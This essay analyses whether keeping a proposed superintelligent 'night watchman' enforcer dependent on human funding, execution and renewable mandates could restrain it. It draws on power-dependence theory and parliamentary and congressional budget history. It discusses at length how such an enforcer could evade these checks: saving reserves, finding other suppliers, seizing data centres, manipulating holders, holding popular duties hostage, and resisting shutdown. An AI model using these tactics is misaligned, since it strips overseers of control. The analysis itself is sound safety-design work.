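# Keeping an AI enforcer dependent on human cooperation as a safety design

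## AI enforcers and what it means for one to depend on people

An AI enforcer is an AI system with the authority and the means to detect and stop breaches of a small set of rules against grave acts, such as one country invading another or a group releasing an engineered virus. Such systems exist only in proposals. People who propose them usually have in mind a superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, because they doubt that anything weaker could police a world in which other actors also have advanced AI.

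An enforcer strong enough to stop an army could also do a great deal else. One way to restrain it is to write a precise mandate listing what it may and must do, then train or verify the system until its makers trust it to follow that mandate. Another way is to keep it dependent on something only people can supply. People might pay for its computers, carry out its decisions, or renew its authority every few years, and they could stop. But this dependence also gives the enforcer a reason to influence the people whose cooperation it needs.

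### The night watchman

In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" is a government that only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. Robert Nozick made the idea well known. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to relations between countries. Its author works on aligning AI (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and wrote the post after a week's visit to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The proposal is the author's own, though Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple discussed a very similar one under almost the same name in 2022.

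In the author's scenario, the United States and China are racing to build ASI, war is possible, the step from human decision-making to ASI will take a year or two, and engineers have more or less solved alignment. A leading power or a coalition then builds a single ASI with the narrow job of keeping the peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of a US–China treaty. The powers first bargain over its duties, then inspect its training closely enough to satisfy themselves that nobody has planted a back door.

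The night watchman's central duties are to stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and it watches the world closely enough to do so. National governments still handle ordinary murders and small disputes. It also prevents anyone from training an ASI that could rival it, or audits such systems, and it keeps improving itself so that others can safely be allowed to build more capable AI. In the author's example, Russia prepares to invade Poland. The night watchman tells Russia that it has seen the preparations and that the invasion will fail. If Russia goes ahead, the night watchman destroys the weapons without injuring anyone.

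The author then adds duties well beyond peacekeeping, including blocking premature claims to outer space and stopping extortion in negotiations between states. One commenter objected that these duties would make the plan fail, since most bargaining uses some kind of leverage and few states would give it up. They also blur the limits of the mandate, which matter most for restraining the enforcer. The enforcer overreaches when it acts outside its mandate, whether on its own account or for a sponsor, meaning a government, company or person that directs it or gains from it. If the mandate covers "underhanded" negotiation, people will have trouble telling when the enforcer has overreached.

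The night watchman would prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders fixed in advance (the author suggests a consensus of the major powers). This makes sense, because an enforcer that any aggressor could turn off would deter nobody. But under the same rule, people who improvise a way to stop a malfunctioning night watchman would be committing a breach under its mandate.

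The proposal leaves open where the night watchman's resources would come from. The founding powers might hand over forces and resources at the start. For its later self-improvement, it might be reasonable to let the night watchman support itself by taking part ethically in the world economy. This is one of the most important choices in the design for anyone interested in restraint. Once the night watchman earned enough to support itself and had its own data centres, it would not need anyone else's money, and the founders would lose any influence their early gifts had given them.

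One variant would make the night watchman depend on states for any use of force. It is proposed as a fallback in case states refuse to give the night watchman the resources for hard power. The night watchman would then use soft power, such as diplomacy, and would not shoot down missiles. This version leaves people the most control but gives the least protection against an aggressor who ignores its advice. Another variant splits the night watchman into separate systems that decide on an action, check it against the mandate and carry it out. That may well catch errors, but all the parts are AI systems, so people still supply nothing that they could withhold.

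### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published in August 2026, moves the problem to interstellar space and gives the enforcer more power. The idea appears in passing in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its makers recommend, in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. Forethought also points to an earlier forum comment in which Avi Parrack sketched something similar, and says that various other people have been thinking along these lines for a while. Forethought worries that a single rogue settlement could grab resources in a wasteful race, create suffering on a vast scale or, if physics allows it, set off a process that destroys everything in its path at the speed of light. Neighbours might learn of a conquest only after millions of years, so punishing it later would be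 useless. Every probe that leaves the solar system would therefore carry an ASI nightwatchman, and no further probe could leave the new colony without a copy.

The nightwatchman would hold a decisive strategic advantage in its colony, meaning a lead so large that nobody there could successfully oppose it. To keep that lead, it might have to monitor industrial build-up and the creation of new ASIs, and it would probably need to audit how the colonists use computing power. Forethought explains in a note that nightwatchmen should be so reliable that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future is well below one. The colonists would govern themselves outside the nightwatchman's short list of prohibitions.

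Very little in this arrangement depends on people. The nightwatchman accepts changes to its rules from "legitimate authorities", for example after a universal vote, but it keeps working if no vote takes place. Forethought also suggests that it might collect taxes and spend them on public goods. If it can compel payment, the taxes don't make it dependent on taxpayers, because they have no power to refuse. Distance makes it even harder for people to withhold cooperation. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, whereas a supplier on Earth would hear of overreach in another star system years late or more. Only the colonists whom the nightwatchman polices would be near enough to withhold anything in time.

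Forethought relies on design instead. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with exactly specified remits, and it treats this as a crux. Without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose the whole idea. That condition is hard to meet. The night watchman on Earth sets a lower standard, accepting a process that the major powers trust "mostly but not entirely". Dependence on people is worth considering between those two standards, when the builders have good reason to trust the enforcer but some reason to want control over it in case they are wrong.

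### Dependencies and off switches

A dependency is something the enforcer needs to act and that people must actively keep supplying. The holder is the person or body that supplies it and can withhold it. A holder who decides to stop supplying it makes a withdrawal.

People must act to keep a dependent enforcer running, whereas an off switch requires them to act to stop it, though people often confuse the two. A train driver's dead man's handle is a dependency because the train runs only while the driver keeps a hand on it, and brakes if the driver faints. The emergency cord in the carriage is an off switch because it does nothing until a passenger pulls it.

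The difference between an off switch and a dependency is clearest when people disagree or fail to turn up. Suppose that a hundred delegates oversee an enforcer and that any decision takes 51 votes. Forty want it to continue, thirty want it to stop, and thirty don't turn up. If the delegates hold an off switch, the thirty opponents are too few to use it, so the enforcer carries on. If the enforcer needs the delegates' cooperation to continue, the forty supporters are too few to provide it, so the enforcer stops. The delegates' opinions are the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether enforcement continues or stops by default when the delegates do nothing.

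An enforcer with an off switch can keep running after most people have stopped supporting it, because they cannot agree to turn it off. An enforcer that depends on people can instead lapse, meaning that it loses its funding or authority because a quarrel or a missed deadline prevented timely renewal. A lapse can leave the world without any enforcement, which might be the worse failure for a system meant to prevent engineered pandemics.

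To defeat an off switch, an enforcer that wants to escape control has to keep people from shutting it down. A capable system might do that by guarding the switch or copying itself somewhere the switch does not reach. To defeat a dependency, it has to keep getting people to supply what it needs, or find another source. Force works well for stopping people from acting but less well for getting years of competent work out of technicians and officials, although threats and bribes have often been enough to get it from human beings. A switch that nobody has pressed in twenty years may also have stopped working without anyone noticing, while a supply that people renew each year is at least in regular use. Even so, twenty years of renewals do not prove that a refusal would constrain the enforcer.

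An AI enforcer can depend on people for funding, execution and its mandate. Funding includes both money and computing power. Execution means that people carry out the enforcer's decisions. For example, it can identify a hidden weapons laboratory but needs police officers or soldiers to close it. The enforcer depends on people for its mandate if the mandate expires on a set date unless they renew it.

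People can physically stop an enforcer by withholding funding or refusing to carry out its orders, because it cannot run without electricity or seize anything without someone to act for it. An expired mandate does not physically stop the enforcer. It has an effect only if the makers built the enforcer to stop when its authority runs out, or if suppliers, states and officials treat the expiry as a reason to stop helping. In the first case, the check depends on the enforcer's design, but people wanted the check in case that design failed. In the second, the expiry works by prompting people to withhold funding and refuse to carry out orders.

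All three also have to be compatible with an enforcer's duty to protect itself. A night watchman that prevents every unapproved attempt to shut it down might reasonably treat a refusal to pay its electricity bill as one of those attempts. Its founders would have to state in the mandate that people are free to withdraw their cooperation, and specify who may do so.

### Dependence in both directions

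The standard account of how need creates power comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and rests on what each needs from the other. He objected to calling some people powerful and others weak as if power were a personal trait, since the same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another.

He defined the dependence of one party, A, on another, B, through two quantities. It rises with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and it falls as A finds other ways to reach those goals. The power of B over A is the amount of resistance on A's part that B could overcome. Emerson then set the two equal:

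Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The difference between the two dependences is the power advantage. If they are equal, the relation is balanced, but two parties who need each other badly can still exert a great deal of control over each other. Emerson built the theory mainly on research into small groups, and he left it to experiment to determine exactly how need, alternatives and dependence are related. The theory therefore gives the direction of an effect but not its size. That is enough to be useful for an AI enforcer, and it requires only that the system has goals that people can help or obstruct.

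Management scholars later applied the same reasoning to organisations. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) recounts Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's argument that outside organisations hold power over a firm, and can constrain it, when they control resources vital to it. This is the hopeful half of the argument for keeping an enforcer dependent. If it needs computing power that people control, they have power over it.

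People also depend on the enforcer for peace, and in Emerson's account this gives it power over them in proportion to their dependence. An enforcer can acquire this power while doing exactly what its founders asked. People's need is great because the enforcer's benefits include protection from death in a war or a pandemic. They also have few alternatives, and the enforcer's own duties keep it that way. A night watchman prevents anyone from building an ASI that could rival it, which is sensible for keeping the peace but also removes the most obvious replacement. A long peace may reduce the alternatives further, since countries that have not needed their own defences for thirty years let them decay.

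Emerson listed four changes that move an unequal relation back towards balance, and each has a counterpart here if people are the weaker side:

- They can come to want less of what the enforcer provides, for instance by accepting more risk in exchange for more freedom.
- They can develop other sources of protection, such as better defences against disease or treaties that work without the enforcer.
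- They can raise the value of what they themselves provide. Emerson had status and prestige in mind, which cost little to give, though it is unclear what would play that part for a machine.
- They can close off the enforcer's alternatives by acting together, so that a supplier it loses in one country does not reappear in another.

The second and fourth look the most practical for human institutions. The first asks people to care less about survival.

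He also described a response he called cost reduction, which leaves the inequality in place. The weaker party changes its own values until the stronger party's demands hurt less. His examples include the worn-down acceptance among members of low castes. A population that has lived for decades under an enforcer might similarly stop seeing some of its overreach as overreach. The relationship would become calmer and more stable, but people would have no more power in it than before.

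The theory also explains what a mandate can do. In Emerson's example, a university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. Authority in this sense is power that a group gives someone for stated purposes and takes back when that person uses it for anything else. An AI enforcer's mandate could work the same way if the group can actually switch sides. The faculty can do so because the dean cannot run the university without them.

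### When people have real leverage

*Lev-AI-athan* applies Thomas Hobbes's argument for an all-powerful sovereign to AI. Its author takes some reassurance from the fact that an AI sovereign's power would rest on technology and resources that people provide. The sovereign would certainly depend on people when they first build it, but whether that gives them any leverage later depends on four conditions.

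An enforcer depends on people only if it needs what they supply. A human committee that approves decisions after the enforcer has carried them out supplies nothing it needs, and a yearly grant that covers two per cent of the enforcer's costs is too small to make it dependent.

What people provide must also have no substitute, and this condition is likely to weaken with time. An enforcer stops depending on human technicians when robots can do their work, and on a single government's grant when a second government offers to pay. Dependent organisations routinely look for such alternatives. The lecture slides *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*, which summarise Pfeffer and Salancik's work, list methods that include restricting information, using one supplier's demands as an excuse to avoid another's, and finding ways to manage without a given supplier. An enforcer can also substitute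 force for cooperation, so the more thoroughly it can overpower everyone, the fewer things it needs from willing people. If it can seize a data centre, it does not depend on the owner's consent, so the decisive advantage that Forethought gives its nightwatchman would remove most dependencies on funding.

Holders must be able to tell overreach from proper enforcement to know when to withhold cooperation. If they can't, they will either withhold it at random, which teaches the enforcer nothing, or never withhold it. Telling the difference is hard because the enforcer has far more information than they do. When it shuts down a laboratory and reports that the staff were making a pathogen, the holders may have only the enforcer's evidence to judge by.

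Finally, withholding cooperation must hurt the holders less than the overreach does. Otherwise they will put up with the overreach, and an enforcer that understands this can discount their threats to withhold it.

The first two conditions correspond to Emerson's two quantities, measured for the enforcer. The last concerns how much people depend on the enforcer, which can cancel the effect of the others.

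### A small model

A few numbers show how the conditions interact. Let g be what the enforcer, or its sponsor, gains from an act of overreach. Let L be what it loses if the holders withdraw, and p the chance that they do. The expected loss is p times L, so the threat of withdrawal deters overreach if

p × L > g.

With g = 10 and L = 40, p must exceed 10/40, or 0.25. A little more than a one-in-four chance that the holders respond is therefore enough. The formula assumes that the enforcer keeps its gain even when the holders withdraw. If withdrawal also cancels the gain, the threshold falls to 10/50, or 0.2.

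Substitutes act through L. If the enforcer can replace part of what the holders supply, it loses correspondingly less when they stop:

| Share of the supply that the enforcer can replace | Loss from withdrawal (L) | Chance of withdrawal needed to deter (g = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Above 0.25 |
| One quarter | 30 | Above 0.33 |
| One half | 20 | Above 0.5 |
| Three quarters | 10 | No chance is high enough |

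In the last row, the enforcer still gets a quarter of its supply from people and would be worse off without it. But even if people were certain to withdraw that supply, the enforcer would lose no more than it gains. People lose their leverage well before the enforcer stops depending on them, which is a reason to distrust the bare statement that an enforcer "still needs us".

The holders' knowledge affects p, which is the chance that they notice the overreach multiplied by the chance that they then withdraw. If they notice half of all cases, they must withdraw in more than half of those for p to exceed 0.25. If they notice only one case in five, p cannot exceed 0.2, so the threat fails even if they withdraw every time they notice.

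The chance that people withdraw after noticing an overreach depends on what they would lose by withdrawing. Suppose the overreach does them 15 units of harm, while going without enforcement would do them 100, because rivals rearm and somebody may release a virus. People who compare the two will not withdraw, and an enforcer that can make the same comparison can predict this. As p falls towards zero, so does the enforcer's expected loss, p times L. Raising L from 40 to 40,000 does not help, because the expected loss at p = 0 is still zero. A harsher penalty can even backfire, since a withdrawal that disables more of the enforcer usually leaves people more exposed.

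The most serious weakness in the idea is that the better the enforcer protects people, and the less they have to fall back on, the less believable it is that they would ever do without it. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* made the related point that the terms of a negotiated exit from the night watchman's rule would depend on what each party could expect if the talks failed. Today war is the last resort in such bargaining, and the night watchman would have removed it.

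The figure of 100 is not fixed, though. If other protection reduced the loss from a gap in enforcement to 10, people would rather withdraw than bear a loss of 15 from overreach, and their threat to withdraw would be credible again. A loss of 15 every year also adds up to 150 over a decade, and holders might accept a single loss of 100 to end it, but only if they look that far ahead instead of judging each year's overreach separately. An enforcer, or a sponsor behind it, therefore does better with many small steps than with one large one, because each small step does too little harm for people to accept the loss needed to stop it.

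The model assumes an enforcer that weighs gains against losses. A faulty enforcer might overreach without weighing them, and the threat of withdrawing cooperation would then not deter it. If people actually withdrew their cooperation, they could still disable the enforcer, provided it could not run without what they supplied. Used this way, a dependency works much like an off switch, except that people stop the enforcer by ceasing to supply it.

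An enforcer that does calculate can also try to lower p instead of behaving well. In the example, it has reason to keep to its mandate when p is 0.3, but if it can lower p to 0.2, it gains from overreaching, even though the amounts at stake are the same. It could do this by persuading holders that nothing improper happened, or that the world without it would be more dangerous than they had supposed. This is opinion shaping, which covers any attempt to change what holders or the public believe or want, from honest reporting to manipulation. Some of it is unobjectionable, since holders need the enforcer's reports to judge it. But the incentive comes from the dependency itself. Emerson observed that mutual dependence makes it "more or less imperative" for each side to be able to influence the other, and whoever needs consent gains from influencing the people who give it. An enforcer that needed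 nothing from people would lack this reason to influence them, but they would also have no leverage over it.

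## Funding that people must renew

For more than three centuries, legislatures have restrained kings and armies by funding them for short periods and requiring them to request more. People could fund an AI enforcer in the same way, by approving its budget one year at a time.

### What people would supply

The enforcer could rely on people for money, computing power, electricity or replacement hardware. If they stop supplying one of these, how quickly the enforcer is disabled depends on which one.

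| Supply | When a withdrawal takes effect | How the enforcer might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | When savings and credit run out | Save, earn, borrow or find another donor |
| Computing power | At once, if people control the machines | Copy itself to machines elsewhere |
| Electricity | When batteries and generator fuel run out | Build its own power plant |
| Replacement hardware | Over years, as chips wear out | Stockpile spares or build a chip factory |

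Money is the easiest resource to approve by vote and to audit, but it gives people the least control over the enforcer, which can save it or replace it with another donor's money. The enforcer can't save computing power, because unused processor time is lost. If people grant it a monthly allowance and actually control the machines, it can't keep running after the month ends unless they renew the allowance. Advanced chips are hard to get elsewhere because very few factories can make them, but a government that stops supplying them may wait years for any effect.

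The founders must also decide whose approval the funding needs. Chafetz (2020) points out in *Protecting Congress's Power of the Purse and the Rule of Law* that either house of Congress can withhold money by itself, because US spending laws need the agreement of both. Two countries in a treaty could copy this by requiring both governments to approve every grant. If each government instead paid half the bill, either could replace the money the other withdrew.

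### Grants with an end date

England's Parliament learned the value of short grants after giving James II most of his revenue for life when he became king in 1685. Later that year he quarrelled with Parliament over his standing army and letting Catholics hold public office. He sent its members home and never let them sit again, which he could afford to do because he already had his revenue. His opponents overthrew him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Parliament then gave the new king, William III, the customs revenue for six months, then another six months, then one year, then four years, then five years.

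Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, put a number on the difference. Let T be the yearly revenue that Parliament could end, P the permanent revenue, n the years until the grant ran out and r the yearly rate at which the Crown discounted the future. As a share of the Crown's income, Parliament's threat to stop paying was worth

T ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T).

William and his co-ruler Mary had about £2.90 million a year. Cox treats £0.69 million of this as permanent, so Parliament could end the other £2.21 million. With one year to run and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the threat to end it was worth £2.01 million, or 69 per cent of the Crown's income. The equivalent percentage for James II was about 7 per cent. If Parliament had granted William's revenue for five years at a time, the same formula would give 47 per cent.

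An AI enforcer might hardly discount the future, in which case the formula gives nearly the same answer for one-year grants as for five-year grants. Long grants would still weaken the check, because the enforcer would have five years to find another supplier, and holders who noticed overreach in the first year would have to wait four more before they could refuse to pay.

Parliament put an end date on the power to discipline the army too. In April 1689, after soldiers loyal to James had mutinied, it passed the first Mutiny Act, which authorised military courts to punish mutiny and desertion only until November. Parliament went on passing such Acts, usually every year, into the nineteenth century. It also banned the Crown from keeping a peacetime army without parliamentary consent. In Cox's account, these rules forced any king who meant to crush Parliament to break the law early, which gave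 his opponents time to organise. An expiry date could help an enforcer's holders in the same way. Even holders who cannot judge whether a raid was justified can easily check whether the enforcer is still making raids a month after its grant ended.

The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, which is the length of one Congress. Chafetz explains that the limit was meant to let voters respond to an oppressive army by electing a new House of Representatives that would refuse to pay for it. The clause guarantees only that Congress must regularly decide whether to keep funding the army. Congress has kept choosing to fund it, so the United States has a large permanent army despite the clause.

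Another American law, the Antideficiency Act, first passed in 1870, governs what happens if nobody decides whether to renew funding. Government departments had been running up debts beyond what Congress had granted and then pressing Congress to pay them, a practice known as "coercive deficiencies". The Act makes this a crime. It also bars officials from accepting unpaid work, except in emergencies that involve "the safety of human life or the protection of property". Chafetz complains that government lawyers have read that exception very broadly.

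An AI enforcer under a copy of the Antideficiency Act could use the exception for human life to claim that all its work should continue through a lapse, since preventing invasions and engineered pandemics always protects lives. Its founders would do better to list the duties that continue, perhaps watching for new pathogens but not closing laboratories. Each duty they add makes a lapse safer for the public, but also means the enforcer loses less from it.

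### Whether the purse made rulers keep their promises

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) makes the best-known argument that it did. The political economist Andy Hall counts their research among the right tools for constraining power in the age of AI, in an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026).

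North and Weingast argue that a king who borrows money has some reason to repay it, because he may want to borrow again. But in a war that threatens his throne, he cares much less about future loans and may keep the money. James I borrowed nearly £100,000 for one year in 1617, and the Crown did not repay it until 1628. After 1688 the Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, where the owners of wealth had seats. Parliament could veto spending and audit the accounts, and in return it voted enough taxes to keep the government solvent, which removed much of the king's motive for cheating.

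Lenders responded by lending more, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, more than earlier kings could have borrowed. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to believe the government's promises.

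Later work casts doubt on the speed of this change. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution and moved together with Dutch ones. Britain also paid no less to borrow than European countries with weaker property protections. If they are right, lenders took a generation or more to lower rates in response to the new rules, and some of the eventual fall had other causes.

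Cox makes a narrower claim that is less vulnerable to this criticism. He argues that the reforms mainly made Parliament confident that the king would respect its rights, so it became willing to vote him more money. Annual tax receipts, which averaged £1.53 million in the two decades before 1685, had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. War with France explains part of the increase, since it gave Parliament a reason to pay, but earlier kings had also fought wars and received far less. The implication for an AI enforcer is hopeful, since people may trust it with more computing power if they know they can stop supplying it next year.

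The English Parliament's refusal to pay carried weight partly because its supporters had already removed two kings by force. North and Weingast think that the first revolt, against Charles I, would probably have failed if he had had a standing army like those of France and Spain. The founders of an AI enforcer would lack this threat of force, because they would have built the system to defeat armies.

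### States that live on oil

If needing people's money makes a government answer to them, governments that can live without taxes should answer to them less, and oil states offer a way to test this. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and region. He found some support for the explanation that oil-rich governments tax lightly and spend freely, so their citizens press less for a say in government. He also found signs that oil money paid for stronger security forces.

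Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons cannot separate the effect of oil from the other differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. They generally found no such decline, and some of their results linked higher resource income to more democracy.

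Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They argued that until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so governments did not yet depend on it. When they looked separately at the years after governments had taken over their oil industries, they found the harmful effect in Haber and Menaldo's own data.

The dispute leaves the general claim plausible but unproven. Even a government rich in oil needs soldiers and officials to obey it, so the test provides little evidence about an enforcer that could do without people. The reply by Andersen and Ross suggests looking at how much of the money the ruler can keep and spend. A night watchman that trades in the world economy but hands all its earnings to a public treasury would be in a very different position from one that keeps them.

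### A gateway for computing power

*Trustworthy Computing*, a 2018 post in a series on designing friendly AI, applies rationing to computing power. It describes a hypothetical "posse" of about twenty AIs of similar ability, which agree with humanity on rules for sharing a large pool of machines. A program called the Gateway controls the pool by issuing cryptographic tokens that let other programs run there for a limited time. The Gateway only applies fixed rules, so it does not need to be clever.

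Suppose the group wants to run a Monitor, a program that checks whether one of the AIs is following the rules. Everyone first inspects the Monitor's code. The members then sign messages agreeing to give it a set amount of computing over a set number of days, and the Gateway launches it. Shortly before the time runs out, a new version has to take over. Another program, the Watcher, looks for AIs running on machines outside the pool.

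If the Watcher or a Monitor raises an alarm, the Gateway shifts computing power to a Sheriff. The Sheriff investigates, proposes a solution for the group to confirm, carries it out and is then supposed to shut down. Its ability to act therefore depends on computing power that others control and that runs out.

The author sees two difficulties. First, the group cannot be sure of bringing down a rogue program unless the Gateway controls every machine the program runs on, or at least some that it needs. Rationing can restrain the Sheriff only under the same condition. Second, a Sheriff that chases a rapidly improving rogue must improve even faster, and it may become too complex for anyone to check. The author concedes that such a Sheriff could "quite plausibly persuade humanity" to give it the whole pool, bypassing the Gateway, and could then destroy all the other AIs.

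This concession applies to any fund that a machine guards on people's behalf. Nobody can charm or frighten a program that follows fixed rules, but people who can change or bypass the rules can still be persuaded to do so. Taking that ability away would prevent this, but it would also leave people unable to correct a mistake in the rules.

The author proposes keeping the Sheriff's job short and narrow, so that small misunderstandings of its makers' intentions have little time to do damage. That may work for hunting a single rogue, but an AI enforcer would have the open-ended duty that the author warns against. The author suggests that a Sheriff permanently responsible for hunting rogues might start altering humanity, or the way computing works, to make new rogues less likely.

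### Outside income

Rulers who cannot get money from their usual source look for it elsewhere. In 1617 James I received £450,000 and spent £486,000. Parliament would grant taxes only in return for limits on royal power. The Stuart kings refused those limits and instead sold monopolies and titles, forced the wealthy to lend, and collected customs duties without consent. By the 1630s the new duties had almost made the Crown solvent and able to survive without calling Parliament. North and Weingast observe that Parliament had made the problem worse by withholding funds, because each refusal sent the king looking for another source.

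A legislature that wants to exert control through funding must therefore also close off other sources of money. The US Congress tried to do so in 1849, when it required federal officials to deposit nearly all the money they receive in the Treasury, from which they can spend it only with Congress's approval. Such a rule needs someone to enforce it. In *The Power of the Purse I* (2026), the law professor David Super, a severe critic of President Trump, argues that the president has been getting round Congress. He cites companies' contributions to a White House ballroom, a share of Venezuela's oil revenue in an account that the president controls, and tariffs that the government collected for ten months before the Supreme Court struck them down. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) reports that lower courts have become more willing to intervene in spending disputes, while the Supreme Court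 has so far largely tried to send them to a specialised court. If an AI enforcer were using such money to build its own data centres, ten months would be a long time to wait for a ruling.

An enforcer can also get income from enforcement. Under civil forfeiture in the United States, police seize cash, cars and houses that they suspect are linked to crime, often even if the owner is never convicted, and in many states they keep much of the proceeds. A federal programme pays local police up to 80 per cent of what they help federal agents to seize. Jefferson Holcomb, Tomislav Kovandzic and Marian Williams (2011) found that police used the federal programme more in states whose own laws let them keep less. An AI enforcer that shuts down illegal data centres would find many advanced chips. If it is allowed to keep them, every raid makes it less dependent on people, and it has a reason to judge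 more data centres illegal.

### How long an enforcer can wait

A vote to cut off money restrains nobody until the savings run out. Suppose that an enforcer needs 100 units a month, holds 240 in reserve and earns 60 a month. Without a grant it falls short by 40 units a month, so it can carry on at full strength for 240 ÷ 40 = 6 months. Its earnings make a great deal of difference:

| Monthly earnings | Monthly shortfall | Months that a reserve of 240 lasts |
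|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 6 |
| 80 | 20 | 12 |
| 90 | 10 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | No limit |

If the enforcer raises its earnings from 60 to 80, its reserve lasts six months longer, and going from 80 to 90 adds another year. Cutting its needs also helps. If it earns 60 and cuts its needs from 100 to 80, the reserve again lasts a year.

The holders may have paid for the reserve themselves. If they grant the enforcer the full 100 units it spends each month while it also earns 60, it can save 60 a month, or 240 in four months. They could prevent this by subtracting its earnings from the grant or by capping its savings, but they need honest accounts to do either.

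During the six months of waiting, the enforcer continues to overreach and loses only its savings. It can use the time to look for another 40 units a month, or to campaign for its own renewal, as human agencies do. The holders have to stay united for all six months, and a coalition that refused to pay because of one scandal may not last that long. Even when the reserve is gone, the enforcer still has 60 units a month, and it may be able to choose which duties to drop.

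### Brinkmanship

That choice gives whoever makes it leverage over the people withholding the funds. When US funding lapses, Chafetz explains, the executive can influence which government employees come to work. It can soften the effects so that the president can hold out longer, or concentrate them where the public will notice and blame Congress. An AI enforcer in the same position could continue the operations that the holders had objected to and suspend its most popular protection, such as screening for new viruses. Founders can reduce this risk by fixing in advance the order in which duties stop.

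A fixed order would not help against commitments that are dangerous to abandon halfway. If an enforcer began to disarm a country in the last month of its grant, the holders might find it safer to pay for the rest than to leave the job unfinished. Super similarly expects that when a president starts a war without authority, Congress will at some point have little practical choice but to pay for it.

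A government may also keep spending without legislative approval. Salamanca reports in *The Constitutionality of an Executive Spending Plan* that at least three American states were operating largely without legislative appropriations on 1 July 2003. Each such episode makes the funding deadline less believable, though few people would want a state to close its prisons because legislators had missed it. Raising money without the legislature did lasting harm in Renaissance Florence, where taxes needed the approval of the city's councils but special commissions could impose forced loans. Ashcroft recounts in *What Is the Power of the Purse in Constitutional Government?* that a series of fiscal crises in the 1430s led to government by emergency commission, which weakened the legislature and opened the way for the Medici family to subvert the republic.

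### Funding outside the annual vote

Legislatures sometimes give up the recurring vote on purpose. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to police lenders. To shield it from political pressure, Congress let the bureau's director draw whatever the job reasonably required, up to a cap, from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Lenders' associations argued that this violated the Constitution, but the Supreme Court rejected their argument in 2024 by seven votes to two. Ashcroft quotes the ruling's definition of an appropriation as "simply a law" that authorises spending from a specified source for designated purposes. Outside the army clause, the Constitution does not require Congress to keep renewing appropriations.

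An enforcer with a standing grant of this kind keeps its funding until people act to take it away, so it no longer depends on them to renew it. Either house of Congress could have cut off the bureau's money by doing nothing if the funding had been annual. Because the funding was permanent, the bureau's opponents needed a new law, which takes both houses and normally the president's signature. They got one in July 2025, when Congress cut the cap on its funding by nearly half.

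In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom President Trump had appointed as the bureau's acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau had enough in reserve and would not draw any money for the next quarter. That November, Justice Department lawyers argued that the bureau could not lawfully draw more money, because the Federal Reserve had been making losses and had no earnings to draw on. A federal judge rejected the argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought asked for money again.

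Congress had freed the bureau's funding from the votes of hundreds of legislators but left it dependent on the one official who signs the request. An AI enforcer with a permanent claim on a treaty fund would have the same weakness if a single administrator had to approve each payment. A sponsor who controlled that administrator could decide how much enforcement took place without asking the governments that paid for it.

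## Enforcement that people must carry out

The AI would detect breaches and order the response, but people would carry it out. Inspectors would enter laboratories, police would arrest staff, customs officers would seize chips, engineers would disconnect data centres, and soldiers would fire on invaders. These people can halt an operation the same day by not turning up, whereas cutting off the enforcer's money may take months to have any effect.

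The enforcer could do without these people if it commanded robots or had access to the right network, so its founders would have to deny it both, for example by requiring an engineer to turn a physical key before any shutdown. It might also take control of other people's machines. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, warns that somebody far better at hacking than everyone else could take over an army's autonomous weapons. A superintelligent enforcer would presumably be that good at hacking, so it would depend on people much less once armies and police forces consisted largely of machines.

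### Judgment without force

Courts already work in roughly this way. In *Federalist 78* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended life tenure for federal judges by arguing that courts would be the least dangerous branch of government. He wrote that the executive controls the use of force and the legislature controls spending, but courts have "neither FORCE nor WILL but merely judgment" and depend on the executive to carry out even their judgments. Forethought gives the modern example of a supreme court that baselessly claims the power to make laws and run the government. The army would be unlikely to support it. Without that support, the court's orders would have no effect, so nobody would need to dismiss the judges.

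Hamilton also saw a danger in this weakness, because the other branches could overpower or intimidate the courts. He thought liberty would have everything to fear if judges came to depend on one of those branches, even if the courts stayed separate in name. An AI enforcer that relied on a single country's army would be in a similar position. That country's government could carry out only the rulings it liked, and the enforcer's verdicts would make the government's wars look impartial. Using operators from several countries would make this harder for any one government to do.

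The comparison with courts is limited because judges publish their reasons and usually decide on evidence that other people bring them, whereas an AI enforcer would gather most of the evidence itself.

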